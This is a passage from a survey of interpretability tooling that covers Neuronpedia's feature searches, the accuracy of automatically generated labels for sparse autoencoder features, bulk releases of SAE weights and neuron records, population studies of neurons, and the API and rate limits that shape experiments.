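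The third search, "TopK Search by Token", appeared in April 2025. Lin (2025) explains in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* that users who cared about specific tokens previously had to filter the results of a text search by hand. The new search lists the strongest features for each token separately, then sorts all of these features by frequency, the number of tokens on which each one fired. Users can also sort by highest activation or by density. In Lin's example, a passage about the Magna Carta, the most frequent feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references.

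In this search, a density slider hides features that fire too often, and a switch hides the start-of-text token, a marker placed before the first word. Activations on that marker can be high enough to obscure everything else.

An invented example shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose three features have these activations on a five-word text.

| Feature | The | king | sealed | the | charter | Density |
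|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.01% |
| G2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| G3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20% |

A text search puts G1 first, because 30 is the highest activation. If the user selects "king" and "sealed", G2 comes first with a sum of 14, ahead of G3 with 10. A token search sorted by frequency puts G3 first, since it fires on all five words. If the user sets the density slider to hide features above 1%, G3 disappears and G2 comes first. Sorting by frequency ranks features that fire on almost anything highly, so it depends on the slider to give useful results.

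The token search works on only one SAE at a time. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a user who wants the top features for each token in every layer has to run 26 searches and merge the results. A text search covers all the layers at once, but it gives one ranking for the whole text or the selected tokens.

### From a word to a feature

To find a feature by label search, a user has to think of the concept and put it into words. The feature needs a label close in meaning to the user's phrase, and it has to rank high enough in the results for the user to open its page.

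Many features fail at the second step because they have no label. Based on the March 2025 totals, this was true of at least 10 million of Neuronpedia's 60 million units, or one in six.

Suppose a model has 40 features related to deadlines. If one in six has no label, about 33 remain. If half of the labels are accurate, a good query might find 17 features, and a user who opens the first ten sees a quarter of the 40. Those ten are a biased sample, because they are features that a language model could describe in a short phrase and that a person would think to search for. The feature mentioned earlier that helps a model name Michael Jordan's sport, but responds most strongly to "synergy", would probably not appear in a search for "basketball".

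A label search can return too many matches. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in two models. Notes on some of these features recorded differences that the label left out, such as activating in algebra or in scientific writing.

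McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. If a label covers k features, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ k bits to pick the right one. That is zero bits for a unique label and about 6.7 for "plural nouns". The average over all 722 features is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely candidates. A search for an accurate label can therefore return several features that match equally well, and the user may study whichever one the site lists first.

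The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to a whole database. Many of the labels in this collection are about singular and plural nouns, verbs and pronouns, so they should repeat more often than labels in a random sample. McCann argues that machine-written labels should repeat at least as often, because language models are given less evidence and write short, general phrases. That is plausible, but McCann did not test it on Neuronpedia's labels.

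Reading the label first can also affect how a person judges the feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, watched three interpretability researchers decide whether labels fitted their features. One of them read the labels before the example texts. The labels for feature 10361 shared the idea of something "missing", and this researcher rejected them after finding few matches in the examples. The researcher later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels, and reversed two other decisions in the same way. The two who read the examples first did not have this problem. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but everyone who finds a feature through a label search also sees the label first.

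### How accurate the labels are

Two studies from 2026 checked large sets of labels and got very different results. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined by hand 200 random features from an SAE with about 262,000 features on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. So 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

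Kim and colleagues estimated that 45% to 51% of the 16,384 features in an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B were well explained, depending on the researcher. Each researcher spent about two hours labelling examples, and a classifier extended those judgements to the whole SAE. Kim and colleagues also built a reference set of 233 features and scored the judgements against it with macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and has a maximum of 1. The researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained unusually difficult features, which partly explains the low scores, but the estimate of 45% to 51% is still rough.

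The two studies also measured different things. Meng and colleagues judged one existing label against the examples with the strongest activations. Kim and colleagues showed three labels from different language models, along with examples from strong to weak activations. Three labels are more likely than one to include a good description. The SAE in the first study was also sixteen times as wide and came from a different model. Neither percentage should be applied to Neuronpedia as a whole.

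In both studies, most of the failures came from the SAE, so a better labeller could not have fixed them. In Kim and colleagues' study, 43% to 46% of features had no coherent pattern, while the labels missed an existing pattern in only 5% to 9%. In the other study, the figures were 77.5% and 11%. Features without a coherent pattern still get labels, and a search can return them.

Meng and colleagues noticed that well-labelled features were more common at low index numbers. In the SAEs they used, the first features are trained to reconstruct the model's activations without the rest, which probably makes those features more general. Someone who judges such an SAE by opening features 0, 1, 2 and so on will therefore overrate it.

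*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two cases that show how a wrong label can misdirect a search. Neuronpedia described feature 1943 as being about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. Feature 31936 had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone searching for verbs may find feature 31936, read its examples and notice the mistake, but someone searching for film titles will probably never find it or know that it is missing from the results.

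Filtering by score might help, since Neuronpedia stores test scores for some labels. In one test, called fuzzing, a language model reads a label and a text with certain tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 of these tests for 500 random features from an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the only SAE for which Chen found many stored tests. The language models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on texts that activate the feature and on texts that don't, was 0.838.

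Chen found that simply answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked could do better, without using the label or the rest of the text. This rule scored 0.979 because Neuronpedia had cut most of the activating texts to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation in the middle. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code because Neuronpedia did not store them. With marks placed randomly on the non-activating texts, the rule still scored 0.880.

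The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Labels also carry information. On ordinary text cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev used labels to predict activations with a correlation of 0.331, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels. But a high score on the stored tests is weak evidence for any single label, because the same score is possible without a label.

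Kim and colleagues also tried replacing human judgement with thresholds on automatic scores. This method identified only 10% of the features in the reference set that had no coherent pattern, and classed 58% of those without one as well explained. Hiding low-scoring labels would therefore leave many misleading labels in a user's results.

Newer labelling methods may help with features that do have a pattern. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to write a label from a feature's direction alone, with no example texts. On high-quality features with low index numbers in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 80.5% of the time. Agreement was about 56% for high-quality features from the whole SAE, and below 7% in the last layer they tested in the smallest model. This method could reduce the work of labelling a new SAE. However, the model was trained on Neuronpedia's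 labels, so it may describe features in the same limited range of phrases.

### Finding a feature for words that start with z

Searching by text avoids bad labels, but the user still needs some idea of what to look for. Lin's demonstration of the token search began with feature absorption, a known weakness of SAEs in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, leaving the general feature with arbitrary exceptions. Kim and colleagues found what looks like an example in Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and the gap appeared only when a researcher compared the two features' pages.

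Absorption makes it hard to find one feature for all the words that start with a given letter. A "starts with z" feature might not activate on "zebra" because a zebra feature activates instead. Lin used a Matryoshka SAE, a type designed to reduce such problems, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its training also measures how well the first n features alone reconstruct the activations, for several values of n.

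Lin typed several words starting with z and looked for a feature that fired on them. He also raised the density threshold slider, since a general feature for z-words should be active in more texts than a feature for "zebra". The results then included a feature that seemed to fit. Lin had to expect a broad feature before he searched, because the slider is there to remove broad features as noise. Someone who typed the same words without that expectation might have left the slider alone and studied the zebra feature instead.

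A handful of words could not rule out exceptions, so Lin used the API to test 427 Scrabble words that start with z, and all of them activated the feature. This was a good test for absorption, which would have shown up as words that failed to activate the feature. The test left out names such as Zurich and Zimbabwe, which Scrabble doesn't allow, and Lin cautioned that the result did not mean absorption was solved.

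It also leaves out every word that starts with another letter, so a feature that fired on all English words would pass the same test. Testing 427 of those other words would only partly solve this. If they were a random sample and none activated the feature, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.7%, the usual 95% limit of about 3 divided by the sample size. In a text of 10,000 words, ten of which start with z, the feature would then fire on those ten and on up to 70 others, so as few as one activation in eight would be on a z-word.

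It would be more informative to draw a random sample of the feature's activations in ordinary text and count how many fall on words starting with z. A user can begin doing this from the dashboard, but only if it shows weak activations as well as strong ones. The search gave Lin a good candidate, and the word list showed that the feature missed very few z words, if any. Whether "starts with z" is an accurate name depends on what the feature activates on in texts that weren't chosen for their z words.

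### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are, and part of the disagreement concerns whether the user already knows what to look for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) divide the uses of SAEs into two groups. In one, the concept is an input, as when a researcher wants to detect texts about dogs or make a model less sycophantic. In the other, the concept is an output, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. They argue that SAEs are better suited to the second group.

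Their evidence for the first group comes from two large comparisons with simpler methods. In one, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, across 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In the other, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting concepts across a set of 500. Prompting and further training also worked better than SAE features for making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAE features don't improve detection because an SAE only approximates the original activations, so its features cannot contain more information than the activations.

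The main example in the second group is a study led by Movva of headlines and other texts. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and then had a language model label those features. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers can then check whether headlines with the labeled concept get more clicks, so they can catch a bad label before relying on it.

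Unlike a label search, that study selected features from the data and turned to labels last, so a feature could be selected without a good label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, also writes short labels for features it has already selected, and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check.

Searching by label belongs in Peng and colleagues' first group, because the user has to supply the concept. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't specify it in advance as the answer, even if the idea is familiar. Anyone could type "surprise" into Neuronpedia, but a researcher who wants to know what makes people click has no reason to try that word before hundreds of others. A program or an AI agent could try all of them, but it would still be limited to the concepts on its list and the features with suitable labels.

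A text search falls between the two groups. The user enters one text, such as a sum or the first line of a poem, and the site returns features that can reveal concepts the user had not thought of. To find out what separates popular headlines from unpopular ones, however, a researcher needs the activations of every feature on thousands of headlines, including activations too weak to reach the top of a list.

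Peng and colleagues' division describes these results persuasively, but they drew it after the results were known, and one of their two main successes was Movva's own work. They also cite newer studies in which SAEs do well with known concepts. They acknowledge another objection, that the most important problems may involve known concepts. For example, a company that wants to stop its model from giving dangerous instructions already knows what it is looking for.

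Label search has limits whether or not SAEs eventually do better in those comparisons. Kim and colleagues, who had an interest in promoting their own tool, make a similar point about interfaces that start from a prompt or a concept. They consider such interfaces effective for targeted exploration but unsuited to finding unknown failures in a large collection. A user who suspects that a model has a feature for flattery can check in seconds, but has to think of any other problem before searching for it.

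## Bulk releases and the study of whole populations of features

A researcher who downloads every feature at once can sort and compare them all, then look at the ones that stand out, without having to think of a concept first. The possible comparisons depend on the contents of the download. Some releases include the weights of SAEs, others include records of what activated each unit, and others include labels with a score for each.

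### Weights, records and scored labels

Other releases of SAE weights followed Gemma Scope. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that other groups would not have to train the same ones. They trained two at each of four places in each of the 32 layers, one with 32,768 features and one with 131,072, for a total of about 21 million features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended Google DeepMind's earlier release to five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every SAE also has a version for the chat model. The team released Gemma Scope 2 even though, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

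The largest public set of precomputed records is Neuronpedia's exports, which totaled over 4 terabytes in March 2025. Lin lets people load them into their own copy of the site and browse them there. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, published records for every neuron in OLMo 7B, an open language model. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model, which took five days on one GPU. Their website shows only a few selected neurons, because nobody could look at them all.

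OpenAI's 2023 dataset of GPT-4's labels includes a score for each one, and covers all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model.

| Question | SAE weights | Records of top activations | Labels with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates each unit most? | Yes, after running text | Yes, within the sample | Only as a short description |
| Which units fire in the same documents? | Yes, after running text | Rarely | No |
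| How does a unit respond to a new text? | Yes | No | No |
| How many units have a label that passes a test? | Only after labelling and testing | Only if it includes scores | Yes |

### How many neurons have a good label

OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. A label with that score accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity, by GPT-4's own estimate. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

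No single page can give this base rate. For each neuron with a high score there are about 300 others, and readers learn little about those from a convincing page about one neuron. But the dataset can't show why a label failed. The neuron may have several meanings, or GPT-4 may have missed its only one. GPT-4 was partly at fault, since people wrote better labels and revising a label could raise its score. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the paper behind the dataset, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) also mention that explanations were too broad.

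Labelling has since moved to SAE features and to tests that take less compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Given a feature's label, a language model had a median accuracy of 0.75 at deciding which texts activate the feature and 0.76 at judging marked tokens. The paper describes these scores as similar to the earlier results. They are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.8, which measures how closely predicted activations follow the real ones. Chen's experiment with marked tokens also showed that high accuracy is possible without reading the label.

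The instructions for writing labels limit what researchers can count later. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* instructs the labeling model to write one concise description, allows it to ignore uninformative examples, and forbids "lists of possible interpretations". A feature with two unrelated meanings therefore gets a label for one of them, or a vague label that covers both. Researchers couldn't use even millions of these labels to count the features with two meanings.

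### Neurons that recur in other training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same neurons appear when a model is trained again from a different random start. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random start. For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most highly with it, which required computing about 39 billion correlations.

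The best of 98,304 correlations can be fairly high by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. They replaced the other models' neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and searched for the best match again. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best correlation with real neurons minus its average best correlation with the mixtures.

Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M, another small model, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold, so these percentages depend partly on their choice of 0.5. The neurons above 0.5 were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to a particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a dedicated neuron.

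The same tables also led to a case study. Training penalises large weights, so the researchers guessed that neurons with large weights were doing something useful. Most of the neurons with the largest weights turned out to be uninteresting, but the one ranked fifteenth had the most uniform direct effect on next-token scores of any neuron in the model. Raising its activation made the model less certain about the next token but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Someone browsing a viewer could have opened this neuron's page, but would have needed figures for all the other neurons to see that it was unusual.

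Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of recurring neurons as more evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for studying most behaviour. Newer evidence makes that less clear. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the transcoders' features nearly copy single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

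In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, transcoder features that copy neurons make up 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of the activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. The share of features that are "really" neurons therefore depends on whether a researcher counts features or weights them by how often they fire. These figures do not contradict the 2024 result, since a transcoder can copy a neuron that would not appear in another model.

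### Features that fire together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that fire in the same passages also point in similar directions. They called the study timely because Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs, had just become public. They used one of its SAEs, with about 16,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block. To measure how strongly two features go together, they tried several formulas, including the phi coefficient:

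φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of blocks in which both features fire, b is the number in which only the first fires, c is the number in which only the second fires, and d is the number in which neither fires. Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they fire together in 10 blocks, the number expected by chance, φ is 0. If they fire together in 50, φ is 0.44.

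The researchers used these values for all of the roughly 134 million pairs to divide the features into groups they call lobes. One lobe consisted mainly of features for code and mathematics. They then compared the lobes with groups based only on the features' directions. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction was 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions.

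These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. The numbers are also for the phi coefficient, which gave the best match of the formulas tried, though all of the formulas found the code and mathematics lobe.

Neuronpedia's exports would not have been enough for this study, because the lists of strongest texts for two features seldom cover the same texts.

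Li and colleagues also searched for SAE features that form parallelograms, as when "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman". The first search found mostly noise. To learn why, they examined the model's activations for known pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals, and found that word length was distorting the shapes. Removing irrelevant directions such as word length made the parallelograms much clearer. Because this improvement was in activations for chosen words, it does not show how common parallelograms are among SAE features.

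### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Gurnee and colleagues ended their paper with several results they could not explain. One was that the most frequently active neurons almost always had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, which means that each of these neurons partly removes what it detects.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used the same measure to classify every neuron in 12 newer models. This needs no text at all, only the weights. Neurons in these models are "gated", which means that each reads two directions instead of one. If x is the model's current list of activations, the neuron adds

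Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where w_gate and w_in are the directions it reads and w_out is the direction it writes. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. With the gate open, a neuron whose w_in and w_out are similar strengthens what it detects, and one whose w_in and w_out are opposed weakens it.

At a similarity threshold of 0.5, 25% of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B write to a direction that they also read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen the direction only when a separate gate direction is present. In all 12 models, strengthening is most common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tend towards weakening. GPT-2, which has no gates, has most of its weakening neurons in early layers, so a distribution found in one type of model may not hold for another.

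*Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026) developed the classification further. According to *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026), that paper sorts neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compares them with mismatched pairs of input and output weights. Readers need that comparison to judge whether a cosine of −0.3 is large.

Oh and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They kept each layer's input and output weights but randomly re-paired them 999 times. In the models they trained, the real pairing scored higher than every shuffled one on a measure of how well inputs and outputs match, which would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the pairing were random. Before training, the score was within the shuffled range. In their largest models, 83% of neurons had output weights that opposed their input weights, up from half before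 training. Training therefore produces the opposition that puzzled Gurnee and colleagues, at least in models without gates.

### Random sets and chosen examples

Gerstner and Schütze also describe six neurons in detail and acknowledge that critics could accuse them of cherry-picking. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, and all six are in the last few layers. Because they classified every neuron too, readers can at least check how common each of the six types is.

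Experiments that disable selected neurons also need to disable random ones for a fair comparison. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies GPT-2's induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. It ranks neurons by how strongly their weights feed into five of these heads. Disabling the top 1,000 neurons removed 19.5% of the benefit from induction, while disabling random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer typically removed 0.1%. Disabling the top 100 removed less than 1%, so a case study of the first few neurons on the list would probably have found nothing.

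Studying many features together also shows whether one impressive result is typical. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) identifies neurons that carry 16 constructs, including "Try" and "Lambda", and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token without them. In the fully trained model, removing these neurons raised the error by a median of 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction error) more than removing random neurons did. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs. For "Try" it was 5.95 nats, about fifteen times the median, so a paper about "Try" alone would have made the effect look much larger than it typically was.

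Some facts appear only in a case study. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches a model for groups of neurons that work together, then examines a group of six that helps predict "an" before a vowel. It tests all 64 combinations of the six, with the other neurons in those layers disabled except for some that are always on. The distance between the resulting predictions and the original ones was 4.56 with none of the six active, 0.68 with one particular neuron active, and 0.06 with all six. Removing that neuron from the full group made hardly any difference, because others could replace it, so a survey that removed one neuron at a time would have marked it as unimportant.

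### Rare and weak activations

Feature records cover only the text that someone chose to run through the model. Neuronpedia's dashboards for Llama Scope use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would fire an average of 0.31 times in a sample that size. If its activations are independent, there is about a 73% chance (e^(−0.31)) that it never appears.

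| Sample | Tokens | Expected activations | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope dashboards | 3.1 million | 0.31 | 73% |
| Dashboard for feature 4563 (Gemma Scope) | 4.7 million | 0.47 | 62% |
| GLUScope | 20 million | 2 | 14% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |

Real activations tend to cluster, since a document that mentions a rare subject once will often mention it again. If the feature fired five times in each prompt where it appeared, the chance of missing it in the Llama Scope sample would rise to about 94%. Short prompts also hide long-range dependencies. The SAEs can process 1,024 tokens at a time, but researchers can't use a 128-token prompt to find out whether a feature depends on something 500 tokens earlier.

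These gaps would bias a count of "dead" features, which never fire. If 1,000 features in a layer each fired on average once in 10 million tokens, about 730 of them would look dead in the records. Someone with the weights could run more text, but would need about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing a given one of these features fire.

Analysing the weights directly can remove the need for a large sample. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose activity depends on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. The method needs one short text for calibration, and the neurons it finds don't have to fire on that text.

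Weak activations are often missing from records even when they are common. Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in OLMo 7B, number 9634 in the last layer, that writes in the direction of the word "again". Its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, and the strongest have no obvious connection with that word. But when both of the neuron's inputs are negative, which happens 17% of the time, its activation never exceeds 1.58 and is highest where "again" is a likely next word, for example after "once". In these cases the neuron makes "again" more likely, although its weights put it in the weakening class.

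GLUScope keeps sixteen texts for each of the four combinations of positive and negative inputs, so it includes examples that a list of the strongest activations would have left out. Its designers had to choose this division before running the model. If another pattern exists among the weaker activations within one combination, GLUScope will leave it out too.

### Choices made before the download

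A release of weights also involves decisions that its users can't easily change. In Gemma Scope 2, every layer has SAEs of two widths, with about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Only four layers in each model have more widths, and the SAEs with a million features cover only one of the three places within those layers. Researchers studying how features divide into narrower ones as an SAE grows therefore have the full range of sizes at only those four depths. The release includes extra training runs from different random starts for only one combination of width and sparsity in each group of models.

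Published research has used the specially covered layers. The studies by Meng and colleagues described earlier examined layers 16 and 31 of Gemma 3 27B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did much of their work on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The special coverage may not have led them to these layers, because Google DeepMind chose layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and researchers might have picked similar depths anyway.

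Defaults narrow the choice further. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the SAEs that Gemma Scope's maintainers call "canonical", which have about 100 active features per token. A shared default makes results easier to compare, but it may also lead many papers to study the same level of sparsity. There was no default for transcoders, so the researchers picked them by hand. They could do this only for Gemma 2 2B, because Lieberum and colleagues had not trained any for the 9-billion-parameter model.

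### The case against counting features

An average over all features makes sense only if the features are comparable. Shabalin and Piotrowski give reason to doubt that they are. They trained transcoders of different sizes from more than one random start and checked which features reappeared. In the smallest size, with about 32,000 features, 94% of the features that copied neurons had a close match in another run, but only about 9% of the others did. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. So a simple average over the largest transcoder would mostly describe features that have no close match in another run.

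A neuron may not be a single unit either. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits one neuron's weights into several "channels", each linked to its own set of words. Removing a channel made its words 87% to 90% less frequent in descriptions of what the neuron promotes, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made them slightly more frequent. The opposite problem occurs if many features share one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form a continuous shape, with many features each covering a small part. If the days of the year worked like this, a researcher counting features might record dozens of date features without noticing that together they form a calendar.

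Defenders of population studies can reply that these problems affect case studies too. A detailed account of one feature is of little general interest if the feature disappears in the next training run, and researchers learned how often that happens only by comparing whole populations.

A correct statistic can still have the wrong name. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) studies how layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. In gated models, most or all of this cancelling comes from neurons classified as strengthening by their weights. Swish is slightly negative when the gate is closed, which reverses the neuron's effect. The number of strengthening neurons therefore doesn't measure how much strengthening takes place.

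The weights also don't show how active each unit is. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) ranks the influence of one unit on another by multiplying the strength of the connection by how much the first unit's activation varies. For example, a connection of 0.5 from a unit that varies by 0.1 gives 0.05, while a connection of 0.1 from a unit that varies by 2 gives 0.2, so ranking by weights alone would put them in the wrong order.

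Looking at examples can quickly expose this kind of mistake. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether single neurons could detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons averaged 0.988 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which suggested that almost every phrase had a neuron for it. They then looked at the text that most activated each chosen unit. That text contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but almost never for neurons. The check required only one top example for each phrase, which a per-unit viewer shows first.

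## APIs, usage limits and AI agents as users

A check like Shabalin and Piotrowski's, which needs the strongest example for each of 1,500 phrases, is tedious by hand, but a program can do this by requesting records one at a time from an API. The kinds of requests the API accepts, and how many it accepts per hour, determine which experiments are practical.

### One record per request

Neuronpedia identifies a feature by a model, a source and an index. The guide to its Python library gives the example "gemma-2-2b", "3-gemmascope-att-16k" and "4232". The source is the name of an SAE, in which "3" is the layer, "att" means that the SAE reads the attention part of that layer, and "16k" is the SAE's width, about 16,000 features. Passing the three values to the function SAEFeature.get returns the record of feature 4232, including its activations and labels.

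Like a dashboard, the API request covers a single feature. A program can't use it to find rare features or features that share a label. It has to fetch the records one at a time and compare them. That takes only a few lines of code, so the design limits a program much less than it limits a person.

Other API requests run the model on new text. Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* lists one that takes a text and a feature, then returns the feature's activation on each token. Others let a program run the text search and the token search, which return only the features that respond most strongly.

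These requests take more computation than serving a stored record. Neuronpedia estimates that reopening a search would take about ten seconds longer without a saved copy, or much longer when its GPUs are busy. It does not save the results of single-feature tests, which use little GPU time.

### Remote access to all activations

Requests to Neuronpedia mostly concern units that somebody has already listed. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which researchers instead send their own computation to the model. NNsight is a Python package, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs.

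The researcher writes ordinary code, for example to read the output of layer 30 and average it over a sentence. NNsight first converts the code into an "intervention graph", a description of the operations and how they depend on each other. It then sends the graph to NDIF, which runs the operations inside the model and returns the results. Researchers can access activations, the model's weights, and gradients, which measure how a small change in one place would affect a later result. According to NDIF, the same code also runs on a researcher's own machine.

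NDIF's service is free for researchers. NDIF's *Get Started* contrasts it with commercial APIs, which let customers talk to a model but not look inside it. The service's hardware comes from a partnership between Northeastern University and the Delta computing cluster in Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains. Its models include Llama 3.1 405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Few university groups could run a model that large themselves.

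Sending the computation to the model also avoids a large download. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for one 256-token prompt take up about 1 gigabyte. Those for 10,000 prompts take up about 10.6 terabytes, more than twice the size of Neuronpedia's public data in March 2025. If the researcher wants only an average for each layer, NDIF can compute it and return a file small enough to email.

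NDIF returns plain numbers, without labels or example texts, so researchers have to decide what to treat as a unit. This lets them ask more questions but requires more skill. For example, they could measure every attention head in a model that has no trained SAE, though they would have no page to browse for ideas first.

### How limits shape an experiment

In the early days of Neuronpedia's API, its developer explained how to get the record of any feature, but asked users not to do it 100,000 times in a loop and offered a data dump instead. The user who had asked wanted data on SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which have 24,576 features per layer, so 100,000 requests would have covered about four of the twelve layers. A download is better for studying the whole model, but researchers had to message the developer to get one, whereas they could start a case study immediately.

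Limits on running the model have a stronger effect, because no data dump can contain results for texts that nobody has tried. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, then its largest model, and let users send up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each in one request. A study of 10,000 prompts would have needed at least 2,500 requests. The table below compares several studies of that size. It assumes that requests run one after another, and that each takes ten seconds if it searches all features and one second if it concerns a single feature. Only the steering rate, 240 requests an hour, is a published limit, and Neuronpedia still listed it in December 2026.

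| Study of 10,000 prompts | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest features for each prompt | 2,500 | 7 hours |
| Activations of 100 chosen features | 250,000 | 69 hours |
| Steering with one feature at one strength | 10,000 | 42 hours |
| Steering with one feature at five strengths | 50,000 | 208 hours |

Studying whichever features respond most strongly takes the fewest requests. Following 100 features chosen by the researcher takes 100 times as many, since each request covers one feature. A researcher short of time might well settle for the strongest features, and would miss any that respond weakly but consistently. Steering takes long enough to discourage good controls. Each request returns the ordinary output beside the steered one, but repeating the last study with a random direction for comparison would take another 208 hours.

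The limit of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, excludes some subjects. A researcher could cut a conversation of 2,000 tokens into eight pieces, but the model would process each piece without the earlier ones as context, so its activations would differ from those for the full conversation. Anyone studying how features change during a long conversation has to run the model another way.

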